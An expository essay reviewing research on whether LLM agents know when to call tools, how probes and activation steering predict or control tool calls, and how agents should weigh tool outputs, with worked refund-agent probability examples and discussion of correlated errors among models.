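
Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible but unproven that models have degrees of confidence. They also doubt that the usual methods would measure them correctly.

The simplest method is to ask the model, "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" But the software picks each word of the reply partly at random, so a model that answers 75% now may answer 90% a minute later. A model could also give well-calibrated answers just by imitating how a well-calibrated person talks.

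Another method is to ask the question itself many times and count the answers, as Yao and colleagues did when they let ReAct search only if no answer won half the votes. The count depends on settings that have nothing to do with the model's knowledge. One of them is temperature, written T in the formula that turns the model's scores x for the possible tokens into probabilities:

p(token k) = e^(x_k / T) / Σ e^(x_i / T).

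Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the refund model answers "eligible" 70% of the time and "ineligible" 30% of the time, which is odds of 7:3. Sampling at temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T, so the model answers "eligible" 84% of the time at T = 0.5 and 60% of the time at T = 2. An agent that searches the record when the more frequent answer falls below 80% would search at a temperature of 1 but not at 0.5, even with the same model and question. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and a sampling method that doesn't exclude unlikely tokens. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it.

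Repeated answers also measure consistency rather than correctness. A model that learned the shop's old 14-day return policy in training may give the same outdated answer every time. Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one, and may cost more than a search.

Developers can also skip the sampling and read the probability that the model assigns to a reply such as "True". For one-word replies, the share of sampled replies that say "True" would approach this probability after enough repetitions. Keeling and Street object that the probability is assigned to a token, not to a claim about the world. For example, the model might split its probability among "True", "Yes" and "Correct", which all express the same judgment.

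A developer can tolerate most of these problems, because a number that predicts success is useful whether or not it is the model's "real" confidence. Ding and colleagues showed that fitting a curve to past results can correct badly miscalibrated answers. But the claim that a model *knows* when it needs a tool is about the model itself, and supporting it takes more evidence than a number that predicts success.

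### Needing a tool and benefiting from it

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate three questions about a tool call. The first is need: a model needs the tool if its score without it falls below an acceptable level. The second is utility, the change that the tool makes to the score:

utility = score with the tool − score without it.

The last is affordability, or whether the utility justifies the cost. If a budget allows only K calls, the best choice is the K calls with the largest gains.

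How much a model needs help limits how useful a tool can be. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a model scores 0.9 by itself, no tool can add more than 0.1. But a model that scores poorly by itself can still gain nothing from the tool it has.

Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Each model did every task first without the tool, then with the tool required, and then with the option to use it. In three tasks, the tool was web search. The models described 500 people, places and things that had come up in real ChatGPT conversations, answered 500 questions based on real users' requests, and answered 314 short factual questions. In the other three, the tool was a calculator. The models solved word problems with very large numbers, multiplied two to seven numbers together, and squared numbers with up to 40 digits. GPT-4o split each of the longer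 written answers into separate claims and checked them on the web, and the score was the share of correct claims.

The table below gives the results for GPT-5.5. The last column is for an imaginary chooser that sees both results for each question and keeps the better one.

| Task | No tool | Always uses the tool | Model chooses (how often it called) | Chooser with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
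| Descriptions | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |
| Users' questions | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.94 |
| Short factual questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 |
| Word problems | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 (29%) | 0.76 |
| Products | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66%) | 1.00 |
| Squares of long numbers | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 |

For descriptions, searching made almost no difference on average because the gains on some questions canceled the losses on others. GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of them, close to the 39% that the chooser with hindsight searched for, but it searched for the wrong ones. It searched for 49% of the short factual questions, although searching improved the result for only 11%. It also used the calculator for 66% of the products, although it needed help with only about 1%, but this hardly counts as a mistake because the calculator was free and never gave a wrong answer.

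The gap between 0.85 and 0.94 probably overstates how much better a good chooser could do. Wu and colleagues describe hindsight as an upper limit, but part of that limit comes from luck, because GPT-5.5 ran at a temperature of 1 and its answers varied between attempts. Suppose a model that gets 85% of questions right answers each question twice, independently and without any tool. Keeping the better answer each time would give a score of 1 − 0.15² = 0.98. Real answers are not independent and these scores were not all-or-nothing, but the example shows that a chooser with hindsight can score very well even when the tool does nothing.

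The open models also chose badly, even though they ran at a temperature of 0, which removes most of this variation. On the descriptions, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B never searched and scored 0.70, although it would have scored 0.83 by always searching. Llama-3.2-3B searched every time. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored below 0.9 without help, searching moved it into a higher score band in 44% of cases. When it scored 0.9 or more, searching moved it into a lower band in 32% of cases. Searching did harm on the item "Sky Blue", for example. The model described the color without search, but when it searched, it found pages about Coventry City, a football club with that nickname, and wrote a description of the club in which only 58% of the claims were correct.

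They also asked the models whether they needed help, using three different wordings. The answers changed noticeably with the wording and poorly predicted both whether the models needed help and what they did next. GPT-5.5 sometimes reported needing help when it didn't, or not needing it when it did, and it sometimes searched even after reporting that it didn't need to.

To test affordability, the researchers told the models they had a budget of $10,000 and what each call cost, then varied the price. Most models made fewer calls as the price rose but still overspent, and Gemma-3-27B and one of the Qwen models often did so even when a call cost more than $50. When the prompt only implied the budget, all the models exceeded it. If a model made too many calls, the researchers counted only the first ones the budget could pay for. The test was harder for the models than for the ideal chooser, which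 could compare every question before spending anything.

### Predicting need from the model's activations

Even if a model's reports about whether it needs a tool are unreliable, its activations might still contain that information. To test this, researchers record the activations just before the model starts its reply, label each task by whether the model fails without the tool, and train a probe to predict the label from the activations.

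Researchers usually report the probe's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs the tool than to a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the probe scores two tasks that need the tool at 0.9 and 0.4, and two that don't need it at 0.6 and 0.1. It correctly ranks three of the four pairs made up of one task that needs the tool and one that doesn't, so the AUROC is 0.75.

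AUROC measures only how well a probe's scores rank the questions. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, so a probe with a high AUROC may still give badly calibrated probabilities. An agent has to calibrate the scores before using them to weigh the time and money a search takes against the chance of a mistake.

The highest figures come from When2Tool, the benchmark introduced in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. It has 18 simulated environments, 15 in which one call is enough and three that require three chained calls. They test whether a model can do a computation, whether it knows a fact, and whether it can follow a long procedure without losing its place. Checking whether two meetings overlap is an easy procedural task, and finding the free slots among ten or more meetings is a hard one. Linear probes trained on 900 tasks and tested on 2,250 others had AUROCs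 between 0.89 and 0.96 for six Qwen and Llama models.

They then used the probe to control the agent. When the probe predicted that the model could answer alone, the software started the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it started the reply with a sentence saying that the model needed a tool. On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Telling the models that tools were expensive cut almost as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because the models also skipped calls they needed. The probe's effect on accuracy varied widely between models, from a 9.8-point drop for Llama-3.1-8B to a 5.2-point gain for Llama-3.3-70B.

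The researchers also compared the probe with other ways of estimating need, using the same opening sentences and the same model, Qwen3-4B. At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe led to 90.4% accuracy. Asking the model whether it could solve the task, and reading the probability of "No", led to 87.1%. Using the probability that the model would begin with a tool call led to 85.6%. Asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100 led to 82.4% accuracy with 0.52 calls per task, while the probe led to 84.8% with 0.46. The probe does better than asking, but asking still has some use, and it may be the only choice for developers who rent a model and can't see its activations. The comparison didn't include estimating need from repeated answers to the task.

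When2Tool makes prediction easier than it would be in practice because its easy and hard tasks are far apart, with sums that range from 20 + 20 to arithmetic with trillions. On tasks of medium difficulty, where the decision is hardest, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.91. On six sets of ordinary search questions, probes trained on each set reached only 0.64 to 0.84. On HotpotQA, they still halved the number of searches and raised accuracy from 26.0% to 28.8%. On Natural Questions, however, the agent saved only 6% of its searches and accuracy fell from 44.8% to 42.0%. These figures are for the best of five cut-offs on each set, so a developer who had to choose one in advance might do worse.

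### Why utility is harder to predict

Wu and colleagues trained separate probes for need and for utility. The table gives the AUROC for the six open models on the web-search tasks, with the average in brackets.

| Task | Predicting need | Predicting utility |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 0.55–0.80 (0.70) | 0.56–0.69 (0.61) |
| Users' questions | 0.54–0.67 (0.60) | 0.53–0.67 (0.57) |
| Short factual questions | 0.50–0.88 (0.73) | 0.62–0.82 (0.71) |

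They conclude that need is much easier to predict than utility. This is because need depends on the model and the task, and the model has already read the task when the researchers record its activations. Utility also depends on what the tool will return and what the model will do with it, neither of which has happened yet. The model can't tell from the words "Sky Blue" that a search engine will return football clubs. Adding a description of the tool to the prompt didn't consistently help.

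The two probes' results seem to differ less than this conclusion implies. Neither probe did well on users' questions. On the short factual questions they did about equally well, probably because searching corrected so many failures that predicting a failure was nearly the same as predicting a gain from searching.

Deciding by need alone can lower accuracy when a model needs help but the tool doesn't provide it. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B scored 0.52 on the word problems without a calculator and 0.28 when it had to use one. When the model chose whether to use the calculator, it did so 5% of the time and scored 0.51. When the choice was based on the need probe, the model used the calculator 43% of the time and scored 0.43. The probe may well have identified the problems that the model was likely to get wrong, but using the calculator made many of its answers worse.

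Agents that answer questions about images have a similar problem. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B, with tools that could read text in a picture, find objects, crop the picture or estimate distances. They made the agent commit to an answer just before and just after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call changed a wrong answer to a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer to a wrong one 9.9% of the time. The other 78.3% of calls didn't immediately change whether the answer was right. Some of those calls may have helped later, so the figures probably understate how useful the tools were.

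Harmful calls can happen because the agent gives the tool's report more weight than its own reading of the picture. In a separate test, the researchers told the agent that a detector had not found an object that was clearly in the picture. The probability the agent assigned to the object being visible dropped to 0.14, compared with 0.99 when it was told the detector had found the object. Instructing the agent to distrust tools that contradicted the picture raised the figure only to 0.46.

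Asking the agent to judge whether each call was worthwhile backfired. It made 5.88 calls per question instead of 2.73, and its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 60.0%. ToolGate takes the decision away from the agent. It is a small classifier that reads the text of the agent's work so far and the call it proposes, and either allows the call or blocks it. Ideally it would estimate

P(correct final answer if the call goes ahead) − P(correct final answer if the agent skips it).

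Each run shows only one of these outcomes, so the researchers used a substitute label, which counted a call as worthwhile if it turned a wrong answer into a right one and the agent's final answer was also right. With a classifier trained on this label and on questions from the same benchmarks, the agent made 1.02 calls per question and used 67% as many tokens, and its accuracy rose to 72.5%. A classifier trained on other kinds of questions cut token use to 64% and left accuracy roughly unchanged. With a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, token use fell to 69% and accuracy again stayed about the same.

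A classifier given only the name of the tool the agent was about to use raised accuracy to 72.1%, which was most of the full gain, though it saved fewer tokens. This suggests that developers can partly solve the problem of predicting utility by recording how often each tool helps their particular agent, even though they may not be able to predict what one search will return. The value-of-information calculation for the refund agent used the same kind of number, the assumption that the shop's record is right 90% of the time.

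### Whether models "already know"

When2Tool argues that models already know when they need tools but fail to act on that knowledge. Its most striking evidence is that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% when it was asked to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, yet a probe could still predict the need from its activations with an AUROC of 0.94. But the model failed because it wrote that it was going to call a tool and then never produced a valid call. It may have judged the need correctly and even said so, so this looks more like a formatting problem than an inability to express its judgment.

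The label is another reason for caution, because it records whether the model failed without the tool (need), not whether the tool would have helped (utility). At best, then, the model "knows" that it will probably fail without the tool. If the model solves a task about half the time, the label also depends partly on luck.

It is also unclear whether the probe detects anything about the model's own abilities. It could instead learn to recognize features that make a problem look hard, such as twelve-digit numbers. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tests this with another probe, trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of calls, this probe led to 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the probe trained on the model's actual failures. The small advantage of training on failures suggests that general difficulty accounts for much of the signal. The paper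 acknowledges that the comparison doesn't rule out surface cues such as number length.

Even a signal that reflects the model's abilities might not affect its decisions. A developer could probably use a probe to predict the length of the customer's message from the refund agent's activations, but that wouldn't show that the agent takes length into account. This is why Herrmann and Levinstein include use among their standards. The experiment with the opening sentences shows that the signal is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the signal, because the researchers read it themselves and then told the model in words what to do.

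To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see what happens. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, did this. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. Asked to "write" a function, Qwen3-8B called a tool, and asked to "discuss" it, the model replied in ordinary text. They kept 500 pairs that showed this contrast and used 300 of them to calculate an average difference in the activations at one layer, just before the reply:

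d = average of (activations for "write" − activations for "discuss").

Adding the direction d to the activations for the other 200 "discuss" requests made the model call the tool every time. Subtracting it from the activations for the matching "write" requests stopped every call. Once rescaled, the same direction also controlled calls to tools for searching the web, querying a database and sending email.

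The effect was weaker in long customer-service conversations with many tools. Subtracting d stopped 37% of the calls, and adding it produced a call in 70% of the turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. Gong and colleagues found similar directions in seven models, but the one in Granite-3.3-8B transferred less well to new kinds of requests.

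They also found a likely reason for unnecessary calls. The harness's instructions on how to format a tool call create a strong tendency to make one. With the full set of instructions, the average probability of a call was 0.85 for a neutrally worded coding request and 0.004 for a request to discuss or analyze the code. For both kinds of request, it was close to 0 without the formatting instructions and close to 1 with only those instructions. So the model seems to start with a tendency to call the tool, which a word like "discuss" suppresses. They traced some of the suppression to five of about 655,000 internal features. When they switched those five off, the model called the tool for 25.5% of the "discuss" requests.

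This direction meets the standard of use, because changing it changes what the model does, but it is less clear what the direction represents. Both requests in a pair contain the same programming problem, so the model is equally able to solve it in each, and the direction may reflect only what kind of reply the user wants. Gong and colleagues did not test whether the calls were needed or correct.

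A better test of the claim that models "already know" would combine the two approaches. Researchers could change the activations along the direction that the need probe reads and see whether the model makes more tool calls. They could also keep the wording of the request the same and check whether a task the model can't do alone shifts its activations toward calling a tool. If neither happens, the information is in the model but doesn't affect its choice, and it would be misleading to say the model knows it needs help.

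## Judging what a tool's answer is evidence for

When a search of the record returns "eligible", the refund agent could conclude that the customer is eligible. It could also conclude only that the shop's record lists the customer as eligible or, weaker still, that the search function returned the word "eligible". If a clerk updated the wrong account, the record lists an ineligible customer as eligible. If the search matched another customer with the same name, the result supports only the weakest conclusion.

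An agent that starts with a 0.7 probability that the customer is eligible, and allows for the record's 90% accuracy, ends at 0.95. If the customer then mentions having already received the money, the agent can lower that figure. But an agent that treats "the customer is eligible" as part of its evidence has given that claim a probability of 1. Bayes' rule can't lower it after that, because odds of 1:0 stay at 1:0 under any ordinary likelihood ratio.

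### Evidence as knowledge

Williamson, in *E = K, but what about R?*, holds that a person's evidence is exactly what the person knows. On this view evidence has to be true, because it is used to rule out hypotheses that contradict it, and false evidence would rule out true ones. So if the customer is not eligible, "the customer is eligible" was never part of the agent's evidence, however clear the search result was.

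The agent may be unable to tell what evidence it has. In Williamson's example, a visitor to a zoo sees a mule painted to look like a zebra. The visitor is wrong about both the animal and their own evidence, which they think includes having seen a zebra. A more careful visitor might fall back on "it appears that there is a zebra". But the philosopher Thomas Kelly has objected that people usually form a belief about the world without considering the safer claim, which seems to leave them with no evidence for a perfectly reasonable belief. Williamson is willing to accept that they have none. On his account, their way of forming beliefs is reasonable because it normally produces knowledge, even though it failed this time through bad luck.

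A language-model agent is better placed than the zoo visitor, because the harness writes the safer claim into the context, labeled as the result of a particular tool call. The agent loses this advantage if the harness later shortens the history to "customer eligible".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Williamson's theory with a rival view that a person's evidence is only their current mental states. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to those states is probably its context. On the rival view, two agents have the same evidence if one reads a correct record and the other reads a forgery with the same wording. That is a fair way to judge the agents, since neither handled its input better. But a shop also needs to know whether the input had any connection to the purchase, and only Williamson's theory includes that in the evidence.

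Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, fits tools more directly. On this theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. But it is hard to decide which process to count. Suppose the shop's record is right for 95% of ordinary orders and 70% of gifts, and a fifth of orders are gifts. The record is then right 90% of the time overall, but that figure is too low for ordinary orders and too high for gifts. If the record shows "eligible", the probability that the order is eligible should be 0.98 for an ordinary order and 0.845 for a gift.

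### Acting on what one knows

Hawthorne and Stanley argue in *Knowledge and Action* that one should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if one knows it. Their example is a ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. Someone who sells the ticket for a cent on the grounds that "I will lose" has reasoned absurdly, even though the premise is almost certainly true. They think the best explanation is that the seller doesn't know the ticket will lose.

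At a probability of 0.95, the refund agent doesn't know that the customer is eligible either, but it can still grant the refund if it acts on something it does know, such as that a record with 90% accuracy lists the customer as eligible. Granting is then worth 40 × 0.955 − 30 = 8.2, and refusing is worth −9.5. This answers the objection that the principle forbids almost every refund. Hawthorne and Stanley answer a similar objection about a driver who has to choose a road without knowing where the restaurant is. The driver can reasonably turn left for a reason the driver does know, such as that three out of five people said the restaurant was that way.

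*Must We Act Only on What We Know?* rejects the principle and argues that people can properly act on some things they do not know. The dispute changes little for a refund, since the payment can be proper on both this view and Hawthorne and Stanley's. The dispute matters more when the agent passes its conclusion to another agent. If it reports "the customer is eligible", the next agent cannot tell that the claim rests on one fallible lookup.

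### Instruments and testimony

People treat a thermometer differently from a person who tells them the temperature. A thermometer can be wrong, but it has no motive to mislead, and its owner can measure its errors. A speaker may lie or leave things out, but a listener can ask the speaker for reasons and hold them responsible for the answer.

The customer's message is testimony from someone who wants the money. The record looks more like an instrument reading, but someone typed in much of it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) distinguishes testimony, which comes from a source that directly established the fact, from hearsay, which has passed through an intermediary that did not. An entry such as "item arrived broken" may only be a clerk's note of what the customer said on the phone. If so, an agent that treats the entry and the customer's message as two independent sources counts the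 same claim twice.

A second language model fits neither description well. Its replies read like testimony and give reasons, but it never saw the parcel and nobody can hold it responsible. The safest course is probably to treat it as an instrument, by measuring how often it is right and giving its answers no extra weight for a persuasive explanation unless such explanations have gone with correct answers in the past.

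### Semantic laundering

Suppose the refund agent has a tool called "eligibility expert". The tool sends the case to a second model, which reads the same messages and replies "eligible", and the harness stores the reply in the same form as a row from the database. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, call this semantic laundering. The system treats a weakly supported claim as well supported because it came through a trusted interface, even though the reply adds no new information about the purchase.

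They define the warrant of a claim P as a pair,

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩,

where O is the set of observations behind the claim and I is the set of inference rules that lead from them to it. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. Laundering takes place when a claim goes into a tool with weak warrant and comes out with strong warrant without any such step. The claim may well be true, which is how laundering differs from hallucination. It also needs no attacker, unlike prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text the model will read.

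Romanchuk and Bondar add that interpreting a claim doesn't automatically preserve its warrant. A model that summarizes "eligible if returned by Friday" as "eligible" has dropped the part that connected the record to the facts. They would therefore have the harness assign every tool to one of three classes:

- An observer reports the state of the outside world, as a sensor or a database query does. Its results can count as observations.
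- A computation transforms existing observations in a fixed way, for example by sorting or filtering them. Its results can count too.
- A generator produces new claims, as a language model does. Its results can never count as observations.

How strongly a claim is supported would then depend on the class of tool it came from, and a generator's output would remain weak evidence however it reached the agent.

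Romanchuk and Bondar compare laundering to a problem raised by the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who showed in 1963 that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Suppose a clerk confuses two orders and marks a customer as eligible for a refund, and the customer happens to be eligible anyway under a guarantee that nobody has looked up. An agent that reads the record reaches a true conclusion with good support, but only by luck, because the support has nothing to do with what makes the conclusion true. According to Romanchuk and Bondar, laundering builds this gap into the software. The second model's "eligible" may be correct, but the harness accepts it because it came from a tool, which has no bearing on whether the purchase qualifies. The harness makes this mistake on every call, whereas Gettier's cases are accidents. The comparison applies only when the laundered claim is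 true, because Gettier's cases all involve true beliefs.

Their main result is the "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing", which rests on three assumptions about the system:

1. The agent's outputs and the tools' outputs belong to one type of proposition, and the system treats them as interchangeable.
2. The system accepts tool results as observations, whatever kind of tool produced them.
3. The system gives each claim a status (assert it, assert it conditionally, or refuse to assert it), and claims generated by a model may influence that status.

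In the proof sketch, the agent's model generates a claim, p₁, such as "the customer is eligible". A tool passes p₁ to a second model, which returns p₂, "the assessment is correct". The second assumption makes p₂ count as an observation, and the third allows it to help decide the status of p₁. But p₁ and p₂ are the same type of proposition and came from the same kind of process, so model-generated claims help to license themselves. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that circular justification is inevitable in such a system, and that a better second model would not remove it. They limit the result to systems that meet the assumptions, and say that assigning tools to classes prevents the problem.

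### What the theorem establishes

The proof shows that one model's output can influence the standing of another's, which is weaker than showing circularity. A justification is circular when the support for a claim depends on the claim itself. If a cashier counts the money in a till and a colleague counts it again, the second total is a good reason to trust the first, even though both come from the same kind of process. It would be worthless if the colleague had just copied the first total. A second model might likewise redo the work or just repeat the first model's answer. Which it does depends on what it examines and how much it relies on p₁, and none of the three assumptions covers that.

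The word "inevitable" is also too strong, because the third assumption is only that model-generated claims *may* influence a claim's status. Under the first assumption, the two claims are the same type of proposition, but that doesn't establish that the same process produced them. Two models with access to different documents could disagree for good reasons.

The three classes have problems of their own. A database is an observer, but it can be out of date. A search engine observes what web pages contain, not whether the contents are true, and a language model may have written them. A program that totals an invoice is a computation, but if a model wrote the program, the total depends on the model's code being correct.

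A generator with a known error rate does carry information. If the second model is right 70% of the time for eligible and ineligible customers alike, its "eligible" raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.845, and an opinion that accurate was already found to be worth paying for. Romanchuk and Bondar's definitions allow for this. The second model's reply is an observation about the model, and the model's measured accuracy is a rule that somebody outside the system has validated. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction: proof that an assistant produced a sentence is evidence about the assistant's output, not independent evidence that the sentence is true. The measured error rate connects the second model's reply to whether the customer is eligible.

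A claim shouldn't be trusted more just because it came from a tool, but models do seem to make this mistake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing in the transcript confirms where the message came from. It also found that models adopt a source's errors more often when those errors match an answer they already find plausible. A developer who tests a refund agent with absurd tool results will therefore underestimate how often it accepts believable wrong ones.

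### A controller that treats every message as a reading

In their position paper, Papamarkou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of generators. They would treat every message, whether from a database, a language model or a person, as a noisy reading of the thing the agent wants to know. A controller outside the model keeps a probability for each possible answer y and updates it after each message:

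new belief in y ∝ old belief in y × P(message | y)^α.

With α = 1, this is Bayes' rule. The exponent α is a reliability weight for the source, and lowering it reduces the message's effect on the agent's belief. When the second model outputs "eligible", the refund agent's belief rises from 0.7 to 0.845 if α = 1, rises to 0.78 if α = 0.5, and stays at 0.7 if α = 0.

The controller learns P(message | y) from past cases whose outcomes are known. For free text, a developer can fit a separate model that turns each message into a probability, and check it on new cases. In one illustration, several agents investigate why a computer system failed. The controller assigns probabilities to three possible causes (a memory leak, a timing error and a change in someone else's software) and updates them as each agent reports. It uses the value of information to decide whether to request another report, and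 it can pass the problem to a person if it remains too uncertain.

They give several reasons for putting this outside the language model. Making the model itself Bayesian would mean keeping a probability distribution over its parameters, which takes an enormous amount of computation, and existing models don't reliably update as Bayes' rule requires. The controller's belief, by contrast, concerns something people can later check, such as whether the customer was eligible, so a developer can measure its calibration and correct it while treating the language model as a black box.

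Some researchers would prefer to make the language model itself Bayesian. Papamarkou and colleagues reply that these efforts have not yet produced a major breakthrough in training, and that even a Bayesian model would not settle which tool to use or when to stop. Other researchers think good prompts are enough. Papamarkou and colleagues largely agree for short tasks with low stakes, and acknowledge that there is little evidence that prompted agents perform worse for lack of explicit probabilities. But they expect explicit probabilities to help in longer tasks, where uncertainty builds up and sources overlap. Another alternative is to train the agent by trial and error, or plan for the worst case, without tracking beliefs. They respond that explicit beliefs make it easier to judge whether more information is worth getting, to abstain, and to hand a case to a person.

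They also admit that P(message | y) may be hard to estimate for free text and may change over time, so the controller could just move the difficulty elsewhere. The value of information is often infeasible to calculate exactly, and a single probability can hide reasoning that users want to see. They propose recalibrating on new outcomes, using approximations, and keeping the original messages available.

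The method they suggest for setting the exponents needs correcting. It scores each source by its cumulative log loss, which is the sum of −log(probability the source gave to the true answer) over its past cases, and gives a source with loss L a weight proportional to e^(−βL). Because the sum grows with every case, a source loses weight just by being consulted more often. Suppose two sources are each right 70% of the time and report 70% confidence, but the agent has consulted one 10 times and the other 100 times. With β = 0.1, the source consulted less often gets more than 200 times the weight of the other. Averaging the losses would fix this. The method could also discount a source twice, because P(message | y) already reflects how often the source is wrong. If that rate is accurate and the source is independent, α should be 1.

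Papamarkou has since tested such a controller with another team, in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026). Six language models wrote programs for nine benchmarks, and the controller tracked the probability that a program would pass its final tests. It could run a syntax check, run the public tests, get a one-word verdict from Claude Haiku 4.5, ask for a rewrite, run the final tests, or stop. The researchers measured how often each check passed correct and incorrect programs, so they were using a generator's output as evidence in exactly the way that is not allowed under the three classes.

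A correct program earned 100, so running the final tests on a program with a 70% chance of passing would lose 20 on average if the tests cost 90, and gain 65 if they cost 5. The controller helped most when final tests were expensive and the earlier checks were informative but imperfect. Simple rules were enough when the final tests were cheap, when the program was probably correct already, or when the public tests predicted the result well. These findings support the controller in fewer cases than the position paper's title might suggest, since it calls for all orchestration of agents to be "Bayes-consistent". Programming is also a favorable setting, because tests show whether a program is correct and provide error rates, whereas a shop that never finds out which refunds were mistaken can't calibrate its estimates.

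### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the refund agent consults two copies of the 70% model, and both say "eligible". If their errors are independent, the odds become

(7:3) × (7:3) × (7:3) = 343:27,

a probability of 0.93. But if the copies always agree, the second answer adds nothing, and the right odds are (7:3) × (7:3) = 49:9, or 0.845. Giving each copy an exponent of 0.5 recovers this figure, because two half-strength messages multiply to one full-strength message. If the shop allows automatic refunds only above 0.9, the agent that counts both answers in full will meet the rule when it shouldn't.

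At these probabilities, granting the refund has the higher expected payoff either way. With a lower starting probability, double counting can change the decision. If the agent starts at 0.3, one "eligible" answer raises the probability to 0.5, which is below the break-even point of 0.6, so it should refuse. Counting the copy as well raises the probability to 0.7, and the agent grants the refund. At the correct probability of 0.5, granting is worth −10 on average and refusing −5, so the mistake lowers the expected payoff by 5.

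The exponent can't be a fixed property of the model, because if the agent consults only one copy, an exponent of 0.5 gives 0.78 when the answer should be 0.845. Papamarkou and colleagues mention a more accurate solution, treating the shared cause of the errors as another unknown in the calculation. Exponents also can't represent two messages that together support a different conclusion than each does alone. Williamson gives the example of a number picked at random from 1 to 100. One perfectly reliable report says that it is 50 or an odd number below 50, and another says that it is 50 or an odd number above 50. Each report alone makes it 25/26 likely that the number is odd, but together they prove that it is 50.

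Different models are rarely exact copies, but they do make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of effective votes is

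k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent voters of the same accuracy. Some of the shared "mistakes" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since people often disagreed about them too. But on a separate task, choosing the better of two replies, the panel was worth only 2.0 votes.

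In the refund case, if two models that are each right 70% of the time had errors with the same correlation of 0.39 and both said "eligible", the probability that the customer is eligible would be about 0.89, just short of the 0.9 the shop requires. The correlation would have to be below about 0.24 for their agreement to meet the rule.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Getting a second opinion from another developer's model should help somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more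 between models from the same developer. However, errors also overlap more between models that are individually accurate.

A tempting remedy is to tell the agent to count each source only once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, show that this can discard real evidence. In their experiments, two sources each issued three reports about a hidden fact. Every report was right 65% of the time, and the researchers varied how far the reports from one source shared their errors. When all three agree, the source deserves this much weight:

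| Correlation between reports from one source | Weight, in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The prompts stated all the probabilities. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count once in all 744 cases, and it made their answers worse, with a typical error of about 0.21. The rule itself causes almost exactly that much error, which implies that the two models' answers were nearly perfect without the instruction. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but it did better when they were copies. So strong current models can weigh overlapping evidence when told how much it overlaps, but a deployed agent usually has to work out the overlap itself.

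### Tracing answers to their origin

Web pages often repeat one another, and models can mistake the repetition for confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested this with false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims when given one report and 71% when given three reprints of the same report. Adding a note that the copies shared a source made no significant difference for Llama, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did take such notes into account.

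Jiao and colleagues gave twelve models five pages about a fictional claim, such as the year a town was founded. In their cleanest test, every page used the same neutral style, and only the citations showed whether the pages depended on one origin or two. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of 100 cases with one origin and 93 of 100 with two. The counts were 12 and 71 for o3, and 0 and 50 for Claude Opus 4.8. The other nine models hardly distinguished the two situations, and GPT-4o accepted the claim every time. None of the twelve is among the strongest models of late 2026.

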